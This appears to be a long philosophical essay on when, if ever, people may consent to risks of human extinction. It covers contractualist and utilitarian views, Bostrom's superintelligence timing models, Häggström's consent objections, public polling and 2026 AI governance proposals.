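The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns explains what is wrong with human extinction without appealing to purposes in nature. She relies on Scanlon's contractualism, under which people may object to a principle only on their own behalf. In a 2017 article she considered four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent a vast number of people from being born.
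- It would destroy the only intelligent life we know of, along with its civilisation.
- It would bring pain or early death to people who already exist.
- It would cause them psychological trauma, such as despair at knowing that humanity was about to end.

She accepts only the last two. A person who never exists has no life that goes badly and no standpoint from which to object. On her view, the end of art or science matters only if it affects someone alive.

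On Finneron-Burns's view, a vote to run a 30 percent risk of killing everyone would be wrong because it would expose children to that risk, and they could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. The loss of the billions who might have lived later would not make the vote more wrong. If everyone alive were a competent adult and freely agreed to human extinction, she would not object to it. Some readers will take this as proof that her theory leaves something out, but she can reply that such an extinction would wrong no one.

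Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, sorts the possible answers by distinguishing the process of going extinct, which may involve terrible suffering or none, from the state of being extinct, when no humans remain. Almost everyone agrees that it would be bad if people suffered or died prematurely during the process, but they disagree about whether anything is bad about the state that follows.

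On an equivalence view, which Torres holds, extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about. Finneron-Burns's theory belongs with this view, although it is about what is wrong rather than what is bad. On a further-loss view, the absence of humans is also bad, or it prevents something good. Jonas holds a view of this kind, as do utilitarians who want the world to contain as much happiness as possible. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no humans. The best-known of them, David Benatar, believes that coming into existence always harms the person. But most pro-extinctionists, including Benatar, condemn killing people to bring about extinction and want people to stop having children instead.

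As McKinnon recounts, the British philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the further-loss view with three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end the human future. With eight billion people alive, an equivalence theorist would say that the second war is worse because it kills another 80 million people, and that the difference between peace and the first war is about 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars.

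The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a reason to care about humanity's future that does not depend on the interests of people who never exist. He asks readers to imagine living out their normal lives knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. As McKinnon explains, he thinks many would lose interest in what they were doing. A scientist might see no point in looking for a cure for cancer, and even everyday pleasures might seem hollow. Scheffler concludes that much of what we value depends on other people living after us. He also discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans can no longer have babies and many characters sink into apathy, even though nobody dies early.

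If Scheffler is right, people now alive have a complaint of their own about extinction, and a contractualist can count it. But the complaint is about losing successors in the next few generations, so it might be no stronger if humanity would otherwise have lasted another million years. It also applies better to a slow extinction than to a sudden one, because if a single attack kills everyone within hours, nobody has to live on with projects that have lost their point.

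### Everyone stops having children, or everyone risks death

Two cases show the differences between these views most clearly. In the first, everybody on Earth freely decides not to have children. Extinction is then certain, but nobody dies early, and the last person dies of old age in about 120 years. In the second, every adult votes to resist the outside power, with a 30 percent risk that everyone is killed.

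Let *K* be how bad it would be to kill everyone now alive, and *L* how bad it would be to lose the human future. Leaving aside what people might gain in either case, the expected badness of universal childlessness is *L*, and that of the vote is 0.3 × (*K* + *L*). Childlessness is worse if

*L* > 0.3 × (*K* + *L*),

which means that *L* must be more than three-sevenths of *K*, or about 43 percent. On an equivalence view *L* is zero, so the vote is worse. Someone who agrees with Parfit thinks that *L* is much greater than *K*, so she has to say that a peaceful and voluntary end would be worse than a 30 percent risk of mass killing. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted the first half of this. He saw nothing wrong with celibacy as such but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes.

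| View | What it condemns in universal childlessness | What it condemns in the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Finneron-Burns's contractualism | Nothing, unless it harms someone against their will | Exposing people who have not agreed, such as children, to death |
| Total utilitarianism | The certain loss of all future happiness | A 30 percent chance of losing both present lives and future happiness |
| Jonas | Humanity's failure in its duty to continue | Staking humanity's existence |
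| Scheffler | Depriving the last generations of much that they value | Living under the threat of having no successors, if people have time to think about it |
| Benatar | Nothing: he would welcome it | The killing, but not the absence of humans afterwards |

The vote would horrify most people far more. Many would also feel that something had gone wrong if nobody wanted children any more. Scheffler can explain that feeling without saying that anyone who stays childless acts wrongly.

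Even a total utilitarian might hesitate to force people to have children. McKinnon considers a world in which most people stop having them and humanity nearly dies out. If each person had a duty to protect everyone's security, the childless people in that world would have a duty to have children. She rejects this because the freedom not to have children is central to anyone's liberty. An outcome such as near-extinction can be very bad without anyone having a duty to prevent it by having children.

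The children's position is also different. In the childless world, today's babies will grow old with nobody younger to nurse them or grow their food, unless they choose to have children of their own when they grow up, in which case humanity will continue. If the risk their parents vote to accept ends in catastrophe, the babies will never have a chance to reverse that decision.

Kwan objects to permanent subjection, but he thinks a people may dissolve itself by permissible means, for example by merging with another, because it will then have no future members who might object.

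### Should outsiders have a vote?

Suppose the enemy's weapons would also spread radioactive fallout over a neighbouring island with 3,000 people. The islanders' vote could then kill three times as many foreigners as there are islanders.

Many theorists of democracy hold that everyone affected by a decision has a right to take part in making it. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) calls this the all-affected principle and criticises it. Under this principle, the 3,000 neighbours would get a vote and could easily defeat the islanders. Some defenders go further and argue for global democracy, because trade and pollution now affect people everywhere.

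The usual objection to giving everyone affected a say comes from Robert Nozick, one of the philosophers who signed the brief on assisted suicide. If four men propose to a woman, her choice will affect them deeply, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Organisations make such choices too. Harvard University turned away 35,315 applicants in 2016, and if they had all had a vote on admissions, they could have voted to admit themselves. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* concludes that individuals and groups may make some decisions without giving a say to everyone affected.

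This does not mean that the islanders may ignore their neighbours. Unlike the rejected suitor, who had no right to the marriage, the neighbours have a right to their lives. The same critique holds that a people may not significantly harm outsiders or threaten their essential rights. So the islanders can't simply go ahead under either the principle or the critique. The two differ on whether the neighbours need a vote or protection.

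For outsiders, protection is a better answer than a vote. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* gives the hypothetical example of Peruvian factories whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. If all 40 million people vote, the 30 million Peruvians can protect their jobs by outvoting the 10 million Bolivians who breathe the smoke. An international commission that had to weigh everyone's interests might treat the Bolivians more fairly. Likewise, if only 300 people lived on the neighbouring island, the 751 islanders could outvote them in a joint vote and so expose them to death through a fair procedure.

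Letting more people vote can also threaten the islanders. In an example from the same work, the United States annexes its zone of Germany after the Second World War by holding a referendum in which Americans and Germans have equal votes. A majority made up almost entirely of Americans would not have made the annexation legitimate. The outside power could try the same thing on the island. The power's millions of citizens would also be affected, because they would gain a harbour, and they could vote to subject the island permanently.

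When a choice endangers all of humanity, a vote by every living adult would leave no adult outsiders, but it would still exclude young children and people who do not yet exist. Jonas complained that representative government represents only present interests, while "the unborn are powerless". Adults who lost the vote would also have the same complaint as the islanders who voted against resistance.

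### A crime of endangering humanity

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon would protect people from such choices through international criminal law. She proposes a new crime called postericide: "Intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Humanity is near extinction, in her sense, when a process is under way that will wipe it out unless the process stops. A person could be guilty even if the disaster never happened, just as a drunk driver commits a crime even if she hits no one.

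In one of McKinnon's examples, a company begins cooling the planet in 2100 by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Fifty years later, the company collapses in a financial crash while the world is still emitting greenhouse gases. The spraying stops suddenly, and global temperatures rise to 7°C or more above their earlier level. Nobody wanted this, but someone may have recklessly ignored the danger. McKinnon thinks only groups such as states and large companies are likely to endanger humanity in this way, though a court would have to try the individuals responsible. She does not blame ordinary people for the effects of their daily lives.

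McKinnon bases the crime on the harm that near extinction would do to those who lived through it, as states collapsed and nobody could count on food or safety. Her argument therefore does not require agreement about the value of future people, and an equivalence theorist can accept it as easily as Jonas could. She adds that a tyrannical world government could also destroy people's security on a global scale, so the same concern could count against submitting to a cruel master, though less clearly against submitting to a kind one.

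If all the world's adults voted to run the 30 percent risk, the most obvious defendant on a charge of postericide would be the outside power, since it had threatened to kill everyone. The officials who carried out the vote might still be reckless, because they knew about the danger and imposed it on children. Their best defence would rely on a test that McKinnon adopts from the philosopher Henry Shue for when we should act against a danger without waiting for exact probabilities. The possible loss must be massive, people must understand how it could happen and see the conditions for it building up, and prevention must not require too great a sacrifice. The officials could argue that permanent subjection was too great a sacrifice. A court would then have to decide how bad subjection is, and judges are no better placed to decide that than the voters were.

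The proposal also has practical difficulties. International criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment, and McKinnon concedes that powerful people might respond to such a law by hiding what they were doing, which could make the danger worse. One leading theory of crimes against humanity, by Larry May, would not cover the offence, because it requires the attacker to target people as members of a smaller group, such as an ethnic minority. McKinnon reasonably considers this a flaw in the theory, since it would be odd for international law to criminalise killing some of humanity but not endangering all of it.

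### How often does a choice affect only those who make it?

A catastrophic choice would be self-regarding only if everyone in serious danger were a competent adult who had agreed to it. A few real choices come close to meeting this condition. After armed men entered their monastery in Algeria at Christmas 1993, the Trappist monks of Tibhirine discussed leaving and decided to stay. Seven of them were kidnapped and killed in 1996. They had no children with them, each could have gone home to France, and the gunmen could not have killed a country's entire population.

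A monastery or a ship's crew can consist entirely of consenting adults, but towns and countries include children. Even the island has one child for every three adults, though it has no neighbours in the original case and its adults all agree. If every adult in the world voted to accept the risk, there would be no outsiders to object, but more than two billion children would be put at risk.

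## Accepting the risk of catastrophe from AI

Building a superintelligent AI might expose all of humanity to a gamble like the islanders'. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. These numbers are personal judgements, because nobody has built a superintelligence and there is no record of how often it goes wrong.

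The islanders would risk death to stay free, whereas people who built a superintelligence would risk it mainly to live longer and better. They might also end up with a master, even if a kind one. The idea that death can be better than subjection therefore does little to support building a superintelligence, unless the alternative is to live under somebody else's AI.

### Bostrom's risky operation

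Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for warning about human extinction, now argues that a large risk of it could be worth taking. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die within months without surgery.

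His simplest model runs as follows:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left.
2. If superintelligence went well, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average.
3. Suppose that launching it now has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately.
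4. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true if *x* is below about 97 percent.

This is the formula from the Cold War section, measured in years, with the good outcome worth 1,400, the safe one 40 and death nothing. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years, compared with 40 in the safe outcome, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

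Bostrom also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before launch and *m*₁ the risk after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching immediately is then better on average if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

| Value of a year after launch, compared with now | Largest risk if people would live 1,400 years | Largest risk if people would live 60 years |
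|---|---|---|
| Half | 94% | No risk is worth taking |
| The same | 97% | 33% |
| Double | 99% | 67% |

In this model, a long enough life makes up for almost any loss of quality. Someone who thought that having an AI as a master would halve the value of every year should therefore still accept a 94 percent risk to gain 1,400 such years. The patients whom the Philosophers' Brief defended would reject the model's assumption, because they did not think more years could make up for living in a way that disfigured their lives.

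Few people value 1,400 years of life exactly 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, though under the simple formula accepting and refusing are equally good. He therefore tries a curve from health economics on which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. In the simple model, his middle estimate of that curve lowers the limits on acceptable risk from 97 and 33 percent to about 93 and 26 percent. If every year is instead valued equally, but the person is cautious in the way Lara Buchak describes and squares the probability of a good outcome, the limits are about 83 and 18 percent.

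Bostrom has since said that the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching increases life expectancy at risks up to 97 percent. It is not meant to show that a risk that high is "acceptable". The paper says that its analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

In a footnote that helps to explain why the caution is needed, Bostrom says that *x* can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the formula favours a plan that is certain to kill 96 people in every 100, chosen by lot, so that the other four can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that plan monstrous. Bostrom has replied to critics that carrying out such a lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. Both are good replies, but they rely on considerations that the formula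 leaves out. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival also has a reason to think the original gamble worse than the lottery, because the lottery is certain to leave survivors.

### Waiting for a safer operation

A patient might put off surgery in the hope that surgeons will get better at it. Similarly, people could delay superintelligence while researchers made it safer, but some of them would die in the meantime. Bostrom's basic model of this choice assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*. The wait that gives people the most years on average is

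*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch immediately. Otherwise they should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). Beyond that point, a further delay costs more years through ordinary deaths than it saves by making the launch safer. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula gives these results:

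| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waits are short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. In the first row, under the model, people should accept a 50% chance that everyone dies because they would gain too little by waiting.

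In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest just after a superintelligence is ready to use, when researchers can study the real system. The best plan in these models is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying the system widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When the system is tested, the best launch date depends on the results, but only if the people in charge are willing to let a bad result stop them. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive research to less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban.

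The best launch date differs from person to person. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, then by the same formula someone who expects to live five more years would do best with a launch once the risk is below about 65 percent, while someone who expects to live another 75 should wait until it is about 11 percent. A real child should wait even longer, because the formula assumes the same danger of death every year, and a child's danger stays low for decades. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He adds that giving extra weight to the worse off would make the best date earlier.

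### Häggström's objections

Bostrom's paper appalled the mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his views on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom considers little except how long and how well people now alive would live. He thinks that if you asked an ordinary person what chance of everybody being killed in 2030 would be worth taking for a life of 1,000 years, she would call the question crazy rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent.

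Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but a young man may want an earlier one for his parents' sake, and Bostrom thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. His discussion covers only concern for people who already exist. Häggström cares about future generations as well, and so do many other people. (Bostrom says openly that he leaves future generations for later work.)

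A defender of the model could say that people are confused and would want the policy it implies if they thought clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism, which he doesn't always oppose, but he opposes a form of it that offers people very long lives in exchange for a 95 percent chance that everyone is killed.

His other main complaint is that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he thinks suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". The complaint is accurate. Bostrom discusses discount rates, caution, fairness between rich and poor, and more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, but he never asks whether the people at risk have to agree. He does say that a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a popular movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons, but there he is considering how public opinion could affect how long a pause lasts,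 not whether the public should be able to give or refuse permission.

The evidence does not fully support the charge of elitism. A doctor can work out which operation would give a patient the most years without implying that he may operate before she consents. But he still needs her consent, and its absence from the paper is more noticeable because Bostrom chose a surgical comparison.

Häggström (2025) had already discussed consent in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, which imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, but at least the driver asked for your consent. Häggström says that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives new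 AI models might endanger.

The Manhattan Project set a precedent in 1945, when its physicists were preparing to test the first atomic bomb. They thought the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but three of them studied the question and recommended further work in their report. The test went ahead. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but those who decided to proceed did not know this, and they had asked nobody outside the project.

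Häggström thinks some risks are too small to need permission, and he would not object to a new model that had one chance in 10³⁰ of ending civilisation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI, and has put his own at 2 percent. Häggström won't name his, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10 percent. He also warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If every release carried its own 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Voters who approved a small risk would therefore need to know how many times it would be taken.

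Häggström argues in the 2025 paper that medicine's standard of informed consent is poorly suited to society-wide projects. If everyone has a veto, almost no large project can go ahead, and anyone without a veto has not given informed consent. He asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", with election campaigns that centre on the risk from AI and voters who understand it. *Full speed ahead!*, a later essay, describes the 2025 paper as insisting on informed consent, which makes that paper sound stricter than it was. But the essay also rejects unanimity, as "tantamount to a blanket prohibition", and asks for at least a solid majority of the world's population.

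A patient's signature authorises a risk to the patient, and a majority that voted to launch the AI could likewise authorise the risk only to its own members, but the launch would endanger everyone. If 70 percent of the world's adults voted to launch, about 1.7 billion would have voted against it or not voted, and more than two billion children would have had no vote. Häggström's rule therefore makes more sense as a minimum requirement. Launching without wide support is wrong, but even with that support, the builders still have to justify imposing the risk on everyone else.

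### Where the comparison with surgery works

Bostrom is right that nobody has a safe option. Everyone now alive will die of something, and with each year that AI is delayed, some people will miss a cure they might have had. A person who is close to death can sensibly accept a risk that would be foolish for someone in good health.

The two cases also differ in what children could gain. On the island, resistance would endanger them for a benefit that might mean little to them. If Bostrom's estimates are right, children could gain a great deal from superintelligence, and a child who would otherwise live for 75 more years would live longer on average with it as long as the risk of catastrophe were below about 95 percent. Parents may accept a dangerous operation for a child who needs it.

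But the baby with the failing heart would die within weeks, whereas a healthy five-year-old can wait. No good surgeon would try to protect her from the diseases of old age with an operation that kills three children in ten, particularly if the operation were becoming safer every year. In Bostrom's own model, people with longer to live should wait longer. He also concedes that an effective treatment for ageing developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer delay. Suppose such a treatment gave people an average of 200 more years. If the risk fell by 10 percent a year, they should wait until it was about 4 percent, rather than 19 percent.

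The comparison works badly in other respects. A heart surgeon can say how many of his patients have survived, and the patient can ask a second surgeon who earns nothing from the operation. The companies that would launch a superintelligence have no such record, and they expect to profit from it. A surgeon has no further power over a patient who goes home cured, but a superintelligence would remain. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that even a benevolent superintelligence would dominate people who could not effectively contest its decisions.

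The comparison fails most seriously on consent. One heart patient can consent to treatment while another refuses it, but nobody can refuse the risk from superintelligence for herself alone. A closer comparison would be a woman who is dying of an infection and wants to try an untested drug. The choice would be hers if the drug could harm only her. But her illness would not entitle her to take it if it might also start an epidemic that killed the whole town, even if her own chances of recovery were excellent.

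The townspeople's refusal would also impose something on her, just as a veto on resistance would on the island. It would deny her a drug that might save her life. But she would die of a disease she already had, whereas she wants to expose them to a new one. Because of that difference, her own benefit, however large, can't by itself justify the risk to them, though it would be cruel to stop her if the danger to the town were one in a billion.

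### A democratic green light

Public debate about AI usually concerns the rules that companies should follow while they build it. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, think that this skips a question. Seth Lazar is a philosopher and Alex Pascal a former adviser to President Joe Biden. They discuss artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can perform any cognitive task at least as well as the median person, and ask whether people want anyone to build it at all. Their argument has roughly four steps:

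1. In a democracy the people are sovereign and should govern together as equals.
2. AGI could change the economy, politics and culture more than any earlier invention.
3. Its arrival is not inevitable. Societies have held back from human cloning, so they can choose not to pursue a technology.
4. A few people at a few companies are now making that choice for everyone, and no company board can represent all the people affected.

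Lazar and Pascal conclude that guardrails are necessary but that democracies should also decide whether AI development may go ahead. It would not be enough for companies to invite suggestions from the public, because they would still decide which questions to ask. Lazar and Pascal want public oversight of private research and a large publicly funded programme that works only for the public interest.

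Superintelligence differs from the printing press and the internet, which sceptics can cite as inventions nobody voted on. People could regulate those inventions after seeing what they did, and correct some of their mistakes, but nobody would be left to correct anything if a superintelligence killed everyone. The cloning example is also less encouraging than it looks, because cloning people offers governments and companies little money and no military advantage.

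Lazar and Pascal would not be satisfied with an AI that was safe in the ordinary sense. If AGI were better than people at designing and enforcing rules, voters might gradually let it run schools, courts and elections, and finally set their priorities, without any rebellion by the machines. Approving AGI could therefore be the last important decision a people made. Walzer denied that a democratic people may give up its right to make future decisions. By that standard, a majority could not authorise such a handover, though it could authorise an AI that people could switch off or overrule.

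The best-known demand for public agreement came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement on superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump, among its signatories. By Rost's count it has since gathered more than 133,000 signatures. As Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports, the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met:

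- there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- there is "strong public buy-in"

Because both are required, the public could not lift the ban by voting to accept a 30 percent risk of death. Scientists would first have to agree that the risk was low. The public would then decide whether it wanted a reasonably safe superintelligence, and some people might still refuse because they did not want to live under one. That decision is much easier to leave to a majority than the islanders' decision.

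The statement doesn't define "strong" or specify whose support counts. The results could differ between a poll, an election and a referendum, and from one country to another. Like Häggström, the signatories treat public support as necessary but don't claim it would be enough.

### What surveys have asked

On the day it released the statement, the Future of Life Institute also publicised a poll of 2,000 adults in the United States. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, said that nobody developing these systems had been asking humanity whether this was all right, and added, "We did", although the poll covered only one country.

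According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), interviewers questioned them between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after giving them short descriptions of the main terms. Among the results:

- 64 percent wanted either no superhuman AI at all or none until there is proof that people can control it safely.
- 5 percent wanted it developed "as quickly as possible".
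- 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development.
- 64 percent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

The first figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI if it were safe with people who would never accept it. The institute's press release mentioned only the first group but gave the combined figure of 64 percent. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, apparently by subtracting the 5 percent from 100. That would count anyone who was unsure as an opponent.

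"Until it is proven safe" is also an easy condition to support, because it sounds as if waiting does no harm. Bostrom asks what people should do if proof would take 30 years and a billion people might die in the meantime whom an earlier launch could have saved. Among the reasons against developing advanced AI, the respondents rated extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power highest. Among the reasons for it, they rated solving major social and scientific problems and creating abundance highest. These ratings don't show how much risk the respondents would accept for those benefits.

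In a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, 94 percent wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. A passenger's chance of dying on a flight is now roughly one in ten million, so people who hold AI to that standard are very far from accepting a 10 percent risk of extinction. The exact risk they would accept is harder to determine, because planes take off millions of times a year, whereas humanity might launch a superintelligence once, and because passengers choose to board.

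*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), an article in the American magazine The Argument, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters carried out between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample said extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of those issues.

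The headline claims more than this supports. Someone may worry about extinction and still put her rent and her mother's medical bills first, especially if she thinks the danger is distant or that politicians can do nothing about it. Others may have agreed that extinction was likely without giving it much thought. In either case the answers are not consent, because expecting a disaster and not campaigning against it doesn't give anyone permission to cause it. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, said that public opinion on AI was still forming and that nothing about it was stable.

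These surveys are good evidence that few people want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, but they don't show how people would vote on Bostrom's gamble. None of them asked people to weigh a probability of death against a number of extra years, gave them weeks to question experts who disagreed, or told them that the result would be binding. For a vote to be fair, people would also need a figure for the risk. The islanders knew theirs was 30 percent, but experts' estimates of the risk from AI are too far apart to provide one.

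### Decisions in late 2026

By the end of 2026, some of the people building advanced AI had asked for limits on how fast it was developed. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, though Häggström had feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage him to press on. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block dangerous training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

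Governments had mostly secured promises. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, and Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI.

None of these measures would put the risk of catastrophe to a public vote. Americans have voted on data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. But opponents mainly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the results don't show whether voters would accept a risk of extinction. A company refused by one town can also build elsewhere.

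Elected governments can decide such matters for their citizens without a referendum, as they do with most laws. Amodei's proposal would at least give the power to stop a project to officials who answer to voters. That would come closer to Häggström's standard if candidates campaigned on the risk and voters paid attention. But only 6 percent of American voters named AI among their top two issues, so candidates had little reason to campaign on it.

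A plan to stop superintelligence could be just as remote from the public. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban anyone from training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than many leading models had already used in 2025. Inspectors would track AI chips. An executive council, at first made up of only those two countries, would govern the agreement. The drafters think a small council could respond faster. They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

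People in other countries would have little say in this halt, and some of them might die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. They would have grounds to complain, but weaker grounds than if the same two powers had launched a superintelligence without asking them, because a halt adds no new danger that everyone will die, and a later generation can end it.

### One country deciding alone

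Suppose a democracy of 340 million people decides to launch a superintelligence with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth. To make the case for this decision as strong as possible, suppose also that every adult is fully informed, deliberates for a year, and votes yes.

The vote authorises the risk to those adults. It does nothing for their children, or for the 96 percent of humanity who live in other countries and whose lives are equally at stake. On the island, the main objection to resistance came from a quarter of the population. Here nearly everyone in danger is outside the electorate. (A company that launched without any vote would have even less to say for itself, since it could claim the consent of its shareholders at most.)

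The country also can't appeal to self-determination to keep outsiders from intervening. Wellman and Stilz disagree about whether self-determination protects a state that wrongs its own citizens, but a launch that endangers foreigners is not just the country's own affair. The third country's navy needed an argument about the islanders' children to justify intervening, whereas any government could justify stopping this launch as defence of its own population. It would still have to choose its means carefully. Scher and colleagues suggest sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting a forbidden project, but bombing a nuclear power's data centres could cause a different kind of catastrophe.

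Foreigners may have other values or doubt the country's figures, and they are entitled to refuse the risk even if they would share the benefits. The country might argue that if everyone on Earth could live for 1,400 years, a 10 percent risk may be good for foreigners too. A surgeon could use the same argument to justify operating on strangers without asking, because he is sure they will thank him.

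The country would do better to show that the risk was tiny. Countries run airports and power stations that slightly endanger their neighbours, and nobody thinks every neighbour must agree. If the risk were as low as the Australians wanted, the demand for worldwide consent would be much weaker, at least regarding the danger of death. At 10 percent, the country is asking its neighbours to accept a far greater risk than any airport would be allowed to impose.

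A democracy's most serious argument for launching a dangerous AI is that a rival will launch one if it does not. It then faces the Cold War choice between annihilation and subjection. Suppose that if the country holds back, the rival's AI carries a 10 percent risk of killing everyone and a 50 percent chance of leaving the country under the rival's permanent control. If the country races, haste raises the risk of extinction to 15 percent, but the chance of subjection falls to 10 percent. If its citizens value freedom at 100, subjection at 40 and death at zero, racing has an expected value of 79 and holding back 60, so they should race. If they count extinction as −900 because it also ends the human future, the values become −56 for racing and −30 for holding back, so they should hold back.

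Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the reasons AI companies have for racing, and adds that explaining behaviour does not excuse it. The rival can use the same argument, and if both believe it, each creates the danger that the other cites. But if the rival were certain to launch and its launch would be much more dangerous, going first could make everyone safer, and the country could defend its own launch on that ground without claiming that anybody had consented.

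In the example, though, racing makes everyone less safe, and the country's citizens accept the extra danger to avoid foreign rule. A woman in Brazil doesn't have that reason, because if the country wins, she may live under its AI instead of the rival's. The race raises her risk of death by half and perhaps only changes who rules her. A unanimous referendum in the country neither gives her a better reason to accept the extra danger nor removes it. The country could give her a better reason by sharing control of what it builds, or it could remove the extra danger by agreeing with its rival to stop.
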